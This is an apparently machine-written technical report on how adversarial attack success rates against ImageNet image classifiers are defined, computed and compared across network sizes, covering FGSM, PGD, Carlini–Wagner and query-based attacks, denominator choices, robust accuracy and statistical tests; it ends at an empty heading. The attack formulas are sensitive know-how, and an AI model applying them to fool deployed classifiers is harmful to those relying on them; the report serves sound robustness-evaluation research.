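# Attack success rate and network size: comparing the adversarial robustness of ImageNet classifiers

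## Adversarial attacks and the classifiers being compared

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel it. Guo, Gardner and colleagues observed in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that seemingly every classifier of natural photographs is open to such attacks when the attacker knows its inner workings. Researchers therefore usually compare classifiers by attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. People often compare these rates with network sizes and conclude that light networks, built for phones and other small devices, are easier to fool than heavy ones. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the kind of attack used and on what "light" means.

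ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which the classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. A classifier takes a photograph's pixel values and computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest number. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which this prediction is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. An image is misclassified once its margin falls below zero.

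Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. AlexNet labelled all the altered images they printed "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, but adversarial changes less than a tenth the size reduced its accuracy to zero.

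*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image an attack produces "adversarial", whether or not the network misclassifies it. The stricter definition of an adversarial example includes only altered images that fool the classifier.

### How much an attacker may change

An attacker with no limit could replace the photograph with another one, so researchers measure how much an attack changes the image. The two most common measures in this literature are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

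If an attacker shifts the pixels of a four-pixel greyscale image, with values from 0 to 255, by +4, −4, +4 and −4, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. If the attacker instead adds 8 to only one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is still 8 but the ℓ∞ norm doubles to 8. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ2 limit allows a stronger change in a few places. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

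The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation norm the attacker may use. Papers state it on two different scales, so it is easy to misread. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, while Carlini and Wagner use values from 0 to 1. An ε of 16 on the first scale is about 0.063 on the second.

Image size also affects comparisons of ℓ2 distance, because ImageNet networks take inputs of different sizes. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and a 299×299 image has 268,203. Changing every value by 8/255 gives the same ℓ∞ norm for both, but an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2 for the smaller image and 16.2 for the larger. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides its ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels for this reason.

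### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. The difference is large on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more meaningful errors, they also targeted the class that the network rated least likely for each image. Carlini and Wagner tried random targets as well as the easiest and hardest ones. An attack's success rate for one of these goals is a poor guide to its success rate for the others.

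Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how much and in which direction changing each pixel would change the network's error. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, and each query may take time and cost money. Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 images when Guo and colleagues attacked it, and some rival methods needed so many queries that attacking one image might have cost $150.

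In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples without access to the victim model, using another network called the source model, and then tries them on the victim. This works surprisingly often. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their examples also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or networks trained on different images. Many papers use "black-box" for both query-based and transfer attacks, although only transfer attacks depend on the choice of source model.

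### The attacks that recur

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves up or down by ε. In the targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

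Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. With 150,528 inputs and an ε of 1/255, the output changes by about 590 times the average weight magnitude, though no pixel value moves by more than one brightness level. Random noise changes the output much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

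Kurakin and colleagues split the single step into many small ones. Their iterated form, I-FGSM, moves each value by one brightness level, recomputes the gradient, and clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. For an ε of 16 they took 20 steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the same kind of procedure from a random point within ε of the original and call it projected gradient descent (PGD).

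The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image and f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and a binary search finds a suitable c for each image. What comes out is an upper estimate of the minimum adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that would fool the network on that image.

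Random-search attacks use no gradients. SimBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, picks a random direction (in the simplest version, one colour value of one pixel), takes a small step along it, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are all at right angles to each other, 100 steps of length 0.2 add up to an ℓ2 norm of at most 2.

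Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a new square if it reduces the margin. The squares shrink as the search goes on, while the total change stays close to the perturbation limit. Because the attack uses no gradients, it is not affected by gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look more robust than it is.

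### Four families of networks

The networks used repeatedly in these comparisons date from 2014 to 2019. All are convolutional, meaning that they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces one "channel" of output, which becomes input to the next layer.

VGG16 has the simplest design, a series of layers with 3×3 filters followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every input. Inception-v3 consists of modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack their outputs. ResNet50 has shortcut connections that carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output. The layers then need to learn only the difference between the block's input and output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

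MobileNet is small because it uses depthwise separable convolutions. An ordinary convolution filters the channels and mixes them in one operation. *MobileNets* (2017) splits this into two layers. The depthwise layer applies a separate filter to each input channel, and the pointwise layer then mixes the channels with 1×1 filters.

For a layer with 3×3 filters, 256 channels in and 256 out, the parameter counts (leaving aside biases and normalisation) are:

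- ordinary convolution: 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824
- depthwise separable: 3 × 3 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 2,304 + 65,536 = 67,840

The separable version has 8.7 times fewer parameters and needs 8.7 times fewer multiplications. *MobileNetV2* (2018) reports a similar reduction in computation, 8 to 9 times for 3×3 filters, with only a small loss of accuracy.

MobileNet is a family of networks. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes version 1's two settings, a width multiplier that cuts the number of channels in each layer and a resolution multiplier that shrinks the image. The three version 1 networks that Su and colleagues tested range from 0.5 million parameters and 41.5% top-1 accuracy to 4.3 million and 70.9%. Version 2 places its shortcuts between narrow layers and increases the number of channels only inside each block. Version 3 comes in small and large forms. It adds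 squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen informative channels and weaken the others, and replaces the usual ReLU activation function with hard-swish.

In the table below, the parameter counts and accuracies for the first four networks come from Su and colleagues. Those for MobileNet v2 and v3 come from *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024), which reports only top-5 accuracy.

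| Network | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Input (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 | 16 | 224×224 | 71.5% | 89.8% |
| ResNet50 (version 2) | 25.7 | 50 | 224×224 or 299×299 | 75.6% | 92.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 23.9 | 48 | 299×299 | 78.0% | 93.9% |
| MobileNet v1 (full width) | 4.3 | 28 | 224×224 | 70.9% | 89.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 3.5 | 53 | 224×224 | – | 90.3% |
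| MobileNet v3 (large) | 5.5 | 157? | 224×224 | – | 91.3% |
| MobileNet v3 (small) | 2.5 | 65? | 224×224 | – | 87.4% |

Su and colleagues list 128, 160 and 224 "layers" for their three MobileNets, but these are the input resolutions in the networks' names. The layer count of 28 is from *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021). The counts with question marks are from Juraev and colleagues, who do not say how they counted. Their counts make one form of MobileNet v3 more than twice as deep as the other, which is unlikely.

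Su and colleagues give Inception-v3 23.9 million parameters, while Juraev and colleagues give it 27,161,264. The difference is very probably due to the auxiliary classifier, a side branch that produces a second prediction during training and is not used for predictions afterwards. In PyTorch, the software library from which Juraev and colleagues took their models, the branch has a 1×1 convolution from 768 channels to 128, a 5×5 convolution from 128 back to 768, and a fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs. Together with their normalisation parameters, these layers have 3,326,696 parameters. Without them the network has 23.83 million, which is within 0.1 million of the lower figure. The choice of count affects the size ranking, because Inception-v3 is smaller than ResNet50 by the lower count and larger by the higher one.

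### What "lighter" can mean

The networks fall in quite different orders depending on whether "lighter" means fewer parameters or fewer layers. VGG16 has by far the most parameters in the table, over five times as many as ResNet50, but the fewest layers. Its top-1 accuracy is four points lower than ResNet50's and 0.6 points higher than that of MobileNet v1, which has 1/32 as many parameters as VGG16. MobileNet v2 has more layers than ResNet50 but about a seventh as many parameters.

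About three quarters of VGG16's parameters are in one layer, the first after the convolutional part. The convolutional part outputs a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, or 25,088 values, and each of the layer's 4,096 units has a separate weight for each value, which makes 102.8 million parameters.

A network's parameter count does not determine how many multiplications it performs per image. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the 3×3 layer counted earlier, with 589,824 parameters, needs about 462 million multiplications on a 28×28 grid. VGG16's largest layer uses each weight once and needs only 103 million. An engineer who wants a small file could therefore reasonably choose a different network from one who wants a fast answer.

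Most explanations of why size might matter for robustness are about capacity, the range of functions that a network can represent. No column in the table measures capacity. Parameter count is a fair proxy for it within one design. Mądry and colleagues, for example, raised capacity by doubling the number of filters in a small network, or by making the layers of a ResNet ten times wider. Parameter count is a much weaker proxy across designs, since 100 million parameters in one fully connected layer may not add as much capacity as the same number elsewhere. If MobileNet v1 is easier to fool than ResNet50, its smaller size may not be the reason, because it is also less accurate and uses a different kind of building block.

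The training method also matters. The networks in the table underwent standard training, which fits the weights to unaltered images and includes no defence against attacks. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues established, attacks the network throughout training and fits the weights to the resulting adversarial examples.

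## How attack success rate is calculated

Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack and in which images they include in the rate. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two networks with similar rates.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set out formulas that later papers have adopted. Let C(x) be the label that the classifier gives image x, y the correct label, and A(x) the image after the attack. For an untargeted attack,

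success rate = (number of images with C(x) = y and C(A(x)) ≠ y) ÷ (number of images with C(x) = y)

For a targeted attack, where t is the class that the attacker chose,

success rate = (number of images with C(A(x)) = t) ÷ (number of all images)

The untargeted formula excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack, because the attacker had nothing left to achieve with them, but the targeted formula includes them. Su and colleagues exclude them in both cases, so their targeted rates are not directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues. If both rates are calculated from the same altered images with the same denominator, the targeted rate cannot be higher, since every image classified as the chosen class is also misclassified.

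For attacks without a perturbation limit, such as Carlini–Wagner, Dong and colleagues apply a limit afterwards and count the attack as a failure on any image that needed a larger change.

Some attackers try several altered versions of each image. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for text and image models, therefore reports both the share of images for which at least one version succeeds and the share of all versions that succeed. If an attacker makes five versions of each of 100 images and exactly one version per image succeeds, the first rate is 100% and the second is 20%. Either rate can also be calculated when someone runs PGD from several random starting points.

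The name also varies. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image classifiers, uses "fooling rate" for the untargeted formula and says the quantity was earlier called "error rate".

### Which images belong in the denominator

The simplest way to calculate attack success rate is to divide the number of images mislabeled after the attack by the total number of test images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate this way for transfer attacks on 1,000 images. Adversarial examples computed on ResNet50 with I-FGSM had a success rate of 33.6% against MobileNet v2, 36.5% against VGG16 and 39.7% against an adversarially trained network, even though adversarial training is meant to make a network harder to fool. The adversarially trained network's rate also stays close to 40% under most of the paper's other attacks,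 while VGG16's ranges from 36.5% to 87.8%. This is probably because the adversarially trained network mislabels almost 40% of the images without any attack, and the formula includes those errors in the success rate.

Unless stated otherwise, this report avoids this problem by dividing by the number of images that the tested network classified correctly. This works well when only the attack changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran variants of the same attacks on each network in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, so all the rates for one network have the same denominator. But when the network changes, so does the denominator. Out of 1,000 images, a network with 78% clean accuracy is attacked on 780 and one with 71% on 710, and the two sets only partly overlap.

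A researcher can avoid this by using only images that every compared network classifies correctly. Su and colleagues did so to check their main results and found the same trends. Only 327 of their 1,000 images qualified, partly because the smallest of their 18 networks would exclude more than half by itself. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues applied the same rule to seven networks in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) and kept 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 38%.

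Images that even the weakest network classifies correctly are probably easy ones, on which the stronger networks have wide margins, so success rates on the common subset are likely to be lower than on ordinary images. The subset also depends on which networks are compared, so adding one weak network changes the images and therefore the success rates of all the others.

In a transfer attack, the source network, the victim network or both may have misclassified the original image. Ozbulak and colleagues use only images that both networks classified correctly. Su and colleagues require only the source to have been correct, and they count every altered image that the victim mislabels, including those that failed to fool the source. This can greatly inflate the transfer rate when the victim is a small network. Suppose the source is Inception-v3, which classifies about 780 of 1,000 images correctly,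 and the victim is the smallest MobileNet, which classifies about 415 correctly. Even if all 415 are among the 780, the victim mislabels the other 365 without any attack, so the transfer rate would be 47% with no perturbation.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack, has a simple relation to the success rate. Suppose a network classifies M of N test images correctly and an untargeted attack succeeds on S of those M. Then clean accuracy is M/N, the success rate is S/M, and M − S images survive. Therefore

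robust accuracy = (M − S)/N = (M/N) × (1 − S/M) = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

The relation holds exactly if every image the network got wrong before the attack still counts as wrong afterwards. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) ensures this by attacking only correctly classified images. If the researcher attacks all images instead, the attack may accidentally correct a few errors, making the measured accuracy slightly higher than the formula predicts.

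Both accuracies and the success rate must also come from the same images, so a success rate from a common subset can't be multiplied by a clean accuracy from the full test set. The attack must also be untargeted. Suppose a targeted attack moves 300 of 710 correctly classified images to the chosen class and another 200 to other wrong classes. The targeted success rate is 42%, so the formula predicts that about 410 images keep the right label, but only 210 do.

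*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of images for which no change within the limit produces a wrong label. Under this definition, the relation between robust accuracy and success rate is exact, because an image that the network mislabels unaltered already fails. But no attack can try every change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and measured success rate is a lower bound.

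Because clean accuracy enters the formula, the two measures can rank networks differently. Take two networks with about the clean accuracies of MobileNet v1 and Inception-v3, and with invented success rates:

- Model A has 71% clean accuracy and an 80% success rate, so its robust accuracy is 0.71 × 0.20 = 14.2%.
- Model B has 78% clean accuracy and an 81% success rate, so its robust accuracy is 0.78 × 0.19 = 14.8%.

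Model B labels more images correctly under attack because it labeled more correctly before the attack, even though Model A has the lower attack success rate and looks harder to fool. The success rate against B could rise to 81.8% before B's robust accuracy fell to A's level. The gap between the success rate against A and this limit is wider for weaker attacks. If the attack succeeded on only 20% of A's images, B would have the higher robust accuracy at any success rate below 27.2%.

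Published results contain such disagreements. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, all tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Swin-B, a transformer with 87.8 million parameters, has 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy. A version of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, has 73.4% and 50.1%. By the formula, the attack's success rate is 32.9% on the larger network and 31.7% on the smaller. Size therefore appears to help if only robust accuracy is reported, and to hurt if only the success rate is.

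The common-subset rule can give yet another result. Suppose that models A and B from the example both classify the same 680 images correctly, and that A also classifies 30 others correctly and B 100 others. Images that only one network gets right are probably hard, with narrow margins, so suppose that the attack succeeds on nearly all of them, 28 of A's 30 and 95 of B's 100. The counts are as follows.

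| Rule | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, with clean errors counted as successes | 858/1,000 = 85.8% | 852/1,000 = 85.2% | B |
| Images the tested model classifies correctly | 568/710 = 80.0% | 632/780 = 81.0% | A |
| Images both models classify correctly | 540/680 = 79.4% | 537/680 = 79.0% | B |

B has the higher success rate under the usual rule only because it correctly classifies 100 difficult images that A misclassifies, and the attack then succeeds on almost all of them. Larger networks are often more accurate, at least within a family, so the usual rule may make smaller networks look slightly more robust by comparison. The safest practice is to publish clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate together.

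Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about red teaming, in which testers try to make AI systems misbehave. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable.

### Estimating the rate from a drop in accuracy

Sometimes a researcher has the altered images but not the originals. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, met this problem when they tested 36 vision models on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. No photograph exists of which a given painting is the altered version, so nobody can say whether the model would have classified the "original" correctly. They used ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes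 as a stand-in and estimated

success rate ≈ (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ clean accuracy

This formula is the earlier relation solved for the success rate, so it is also inaccurate when the attack corrects some of the classifier's errors. If the attack succeeds on S of the M correctly classified images and corrects R of the misclassified ones, the classifier labels M − S + R images correctly after the attack. The estimate is then (S − R)/M, which is R/M below the true success rate of S/M.

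Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 240 of these but correctly classify 24 of the 200 it had gotten wrong. The true success rate is 240/800, or 30%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 58.4%, so the estimate based on the drop in accuracy is 21.6/80, or 27%. The estimate is three percentage points too low because the 24 corrected images, which equal 3% of 800, offset some of the attack's successes.

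Zimmerli and colleagues checked the estimate on 19 attacks for which they had the originals. Over all 684 combinations of model and attack, it was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93, and they attribute the shortfall to these accidental corrections. Such corrections are fairly likely with their attacks, which shift colours, overlay geometric patterns or add noise and blur without using the model, so a model that misclassified the original may classify the altered image correctly by chance. PGD should rarely correct an error, because it alters each image to make the correct label less likely.

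They conclude that the estimate still ranks models consistently. That is plausible for models whose rates are far apart, but the bias varies between models. If an attack corrects a tenth of a model's errors, a model with 71% clean accuracy gains 29 correct images for every 710 it originally classified correctly, so its estimated rate is 4.1 points too low. For a model with 78% clean accuracy, the gain is 22 per 780, and the estimate is 2.8 points too low. This makes the less accurate model look 1.3 points more robust relative to the other. The 684 checks used the real originals, so they could not measure another source of error. With ImageNet-R, part of the drop in accuracy may arise because the photographs and the paintings show different objects in different settings.

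### Easy and hard images

Even with a fixed rule for the denominator, the rate depends on which images the researcher uses. To measure how much, Ozbulak and colleagues attacked their 19,025 images with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and a version of I-FGSM with momentum, and tested whether adversarial examples computed on each of the seven networks fooled the other six.

They then split the images without using an attack. They added random noise to each image or changed its contrast, and called the image fragile if this changed the label given by at least one network. About half the images (9,615) were fragile, and the other 9,410 were hard. When they computed adversarial examples with PGD on ResNet50 and tried them on VGG16, the success rate was 32% for all images, 51% for the fragile ones and 15% for the hard ones. The attack and both networks were the same each time, and all the networks had classified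 every original image correctly.

A network's output partly predicts which images are easy to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means the top two classes were almost equally probable. Under PGD, this ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and −0.64 with the size of the ℓ2 change needed. This fits the idea that images with narrow margins are easier to attack, though the correlations are moderate.

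Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, report that images are easier to attack when the main object is small or has little texture. To calculate their measure, object texture intensity, they apply a standard edge filter to the image, add up the filter's output inside the object's outline, and divide by the size of the whole image. This requires no access to the classifier under attack. They ranked all 50,000 validation images by this score and took the 10% that should be easiest to attack. The success rate of transfer attacks was 13.39 percentage points higher on these images than on randomly chosen ones, averaged over six attacks, two source models and eight victims. The gain was 6.79 points for targeted attacks and 12.24 points for adversarially trained victims.

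They suggest that a small or blurred object gives the classifier less information, so the image starts out closer to the boundary with another class. But their counting rule probably inflates the effect, because they divide by all the images and do not mention removing those the classifier already misclassified. Small, faint objects are harder to recognise, so some of the extra "successes" may be ordinary errors. If clean accuracy were 70% on the selected images and 80% on random ones, and the attack succeeded on 70% of correctly classified images in both groups, this rule would still show a success rate three percentage points higher for the selected images.

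Success rates from two papers may differ because the papers used different images. Comparing a MobileNet result on one set of 1,000 images with a ResNet50 result on another is therefore a poor way to judge how network size affects attack success rate.

### Sampling error

If the images are a random sample, standard statistics gives the uncertainty that the choice of images causes. For a success rate p measured on n images, the approximate 95% interval is

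p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for an attack success rate p is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of images in the rate's denominator. At 90% success on 1,000 images, the interval is about ±1.9 percentage points. However, n is usually smaller than the test set. If the network classified 710 of the 1,000 images correctly, n is 710 and the interval is ±2.2 points. On a common subset of 327 images, it is ±3.3 points. The interval is widest at 50% success, at ±3.1 points on 1,000 images.

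The interval formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the attack could never fail. A better rule for this case is that the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of images, or 0.3% here.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested how sampling affects transfer success rates. They drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, recorded the rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest and highest rates for the same pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, which is close to what chance alone would produce. At a success rate near 50%, rates from samples of 1,000 images have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws normally lie between seven and eight standard deviations apart, or about 12 points. Two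 research groups that each draw one sample will usually get rates much closer together than that.

Sampling error could also explain the difference in success rate between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-T, which is 1.1 points, since each rate has an interval of more than ±3 points. It could explain their three-point difference in robust accuracy too, at least if one treats the two results as independent.

### Testing two networks on the same images

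The two results are not independent, however, because both networks were tested on the same 1,000 photographs. An image's difficulty for the attack tends to be similar across many networks, so the outcomes are correlated. A paired test makes use of this correlation by counting only the images on which the attack succeeds against one network and fails against the other.

Suppose that two networks both classify the same 700 images correctly, and that an attack succeeds on 560 of them against model C and on 581 against model D. The rates are 80% and 83%. If one treats them as two separate samples, the difference is 3 points with a 95% interval of ±4.1, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the results for individual images are these:

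| | Attack succeeds on D | Attack fails on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds on C** | 548 | 12 |
| **Attack fails on C** | 33 | 107 |

On 655 images the outcome is the same for both networks, and these images cannot show which is easier to fool. The remaining 45 can. If the networks were equally vulnerable, the 45 should split about evenly, but they split 12 to 33. McNemar's test measures how unusual this is. With b and c as the two unequal counts, its statistic is

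(b − c)²/(b + c) = (12 − 33)²/45 = 9.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9.8 or more less than 0.2% of the time. The paired interval for the difference is 3 ± 1.9 points. The data are therefore fairly strong evidence that D is easier to fool with this attack, although they looked inconclusive before.

Readers could not have learned this from the two success rates alone. Suppose the rates were still 80% and 83%, but the attack succeeded on C alone for 100 images and on D alone for 121. The statistic would be 21²/221, or 2.0, and the difference could well be due to chance. Readers can therefore run the test only if the researchers publish the outcome for each image.

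McNemar's test for success rates requires images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, which again biases the comparison towards easy images. Testing robust accuracy instead avoids this bias. Each network labels each of the 1,000 images either correctly or incorrectly under attack, so no image has to be left out.

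## How the perturbation limit and the attack's strength change the rate

An attack success rate is measured for one network, using one attack and one perturbation limit. Raising the limit or using a stronger attack increases the rate, but the increase can be larger for some networks than for others. The same networks can therefore rank differently under a different limit or attack.

### Minimum adversarial distance

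Let d(x) be the minimum adversarial distance of a correctly classified image x. If the attacker may use any change up to ε, a perfect untargeted attack succeeds on the image exactly when d(x) ≤ ε. With M as the number of images the network classifies correctly,

success rate at ε = (number of these images with d(x) ≤ ε) ÷ M

Plotted against ε, the rate starts at zero, never falls, and reaches 100% at the distance of the hardest image.

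A real attack can miss adversarial examples, so its success rate at any ε is only a lower bound on a network's vulnerability, and the network with the higher rate may not be the more vulnerable one. If an attack succeeds on 60% of one network's images and 70% of another's, a better attack might succeed on 95% of the first network's images and 75% of the second's. The comparison is reliable only if the attack is close to perfect on both networks, or at least misses about the same share on each.

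### Curves that cross

Two networks can rank differently at different perturbation limits, even under a perfect attack. For example, half of model A's images might have a minimum adversarial distance of 1/255 and the other half 8/255, while all of model B's have a distance of 4/255.

| Perturbation limit | Success rate on A | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 50% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 50% | 0% |
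| 4/255 | 50% | 100% |
| 7/255 | 50% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |

A looks worse than B at 2/255 but better at 4/255, and both fail completely at 8/255. Real distances are spread out more smoothly, but two networks' curves will still cross if one network has both more very easy images and more very hard ones.

Averaging the distances is one way to avoid choosing a limit. The average equals the area between the success curve and the 100% line. For A this is 1/255, because no attack succeeds below that limit, plus half of the remaining 7/255, which gives 4.5/255. For B it is 4/255. A is slightly more robust by this measure, but an engineer who expects changes of at most 2/255 should still prefer B. The average also depends heavily on the hard images. If A's harder half had a distance of 6/255 instead of 8/255, A's average would fall to 3.5/255 and the order would reverse, although the success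 rates at limits below 6/255 would stay the same.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that defended networks often change rank when ε is moved from the limits RobustBench uses. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. Changes of rank can exaggerate the problem, since a network can move two places with very little change in its robust accuracy if others have similar scores. Still, a ranking in which every network moves is weak evidence about which of two neighbouring networks is more robust.

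### Rates near 100%

Standard ImageNet networks have small minimum adversarial distances, so the success rates of strong white-box attacks often saturate, reaching nearly 100% at the perturbation limits that researchers use. Rates of 99.8% and 100% on 1,000 images differ by only two images, and they don't measure how much of the allowed perturbation the attack needed.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, attacked Inception-v3 and version 2 of ResNet50 with a form of PGD that limits the ℓ2 norm. They ran it at several limits and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The attack succeeded on 100% of the correctly classified images for both networks, but ResNet50 needed changes about twice as large, averaging 3.63 compared with 1.80 for Inception-v3.

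The distances are upper estimates. On the same networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 99% of images with average changes of 4.91 and 9.84, about 2.7 times as large as those of PGD. This is surprising because the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find small changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its optimiser may handle the penalty on the ℓ2 norm poorly. The two networks ranked in the same order under PGD, Carlini–Wagner and FGSM. The ratio between their average changes was about 2 for the first two attacks but only 1.4 for FGSM, which had success rates of 97% and 92%.

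Averages like these cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, which can make a weak attack look efficient. If four images have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the attack fails on the last one, the average falls from 4 to 2. The median over all images is safer, with each failure counted as a distance larger than any success. As long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, the exact distances of the hardest ones don't affect this median.

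*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends summarising attacks without a perturbation limit by their mean or median distance, because their success rate should always reach 100%. Su and colleagues took this approach with their 18 networks. I-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner succeeded almost every time, so the researchers used a binary search to find the smallest setting of each attack that worked, then compared the networks by the size of the resulting changes.

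### How researchers draw the curves

Dong and colleagues argue that a rate measured at one or a few perturbation limits gives an incomplete picture, so they plot two kinds of curve instead. The first shows accuracy or success rate against the perturbation limit, ε. An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier needs only one run per image to produce this curve, because the researcher can then count how many of those changes are smaller than each ε.

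For an attack with a fixed limit, such as PGD, finding the smallest limit at which it succeeds takes a separate search for each image. Suppose this limit lies between 0 and 16/255. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, and then succeeds at 6/255 and 5/255, the researcher knows after four runs that the limit lies between 4/255 and 5/255. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a later benchmark from the same group, also uses a binary search to draw curves for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

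Binary search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one limit also succeeds at every larger one. That is true of a perfect attack but not of FGSM, which tries only one point at each limit and may step over a small region where the classifier is wrong. This is probably why Dong and colleagues, in their appendix, describe running a line search for FGSM before the binary search.

Their second kind of curve shows accuracy or success rate against attack strength, measured in iterations or queries. They consider a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations more resistant than one that does so after 10. This is reasonable for query-based attacks, because each query uses some of the attacker's resources. It is less convincing for white-box attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can run another 90 iterations in seconds. A slow fall in accuracy may only mean that the attack's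 settings are poorly suited to that network.

In their tests, the ranking of the defences changed with both the perturbation limit and the number of attack iterations. Their ImageNet results are not a test of network size, because six of the eight models are Inception-v3 with different defences or none, and the other two are modified or specially trained ResNets.

### One step or many

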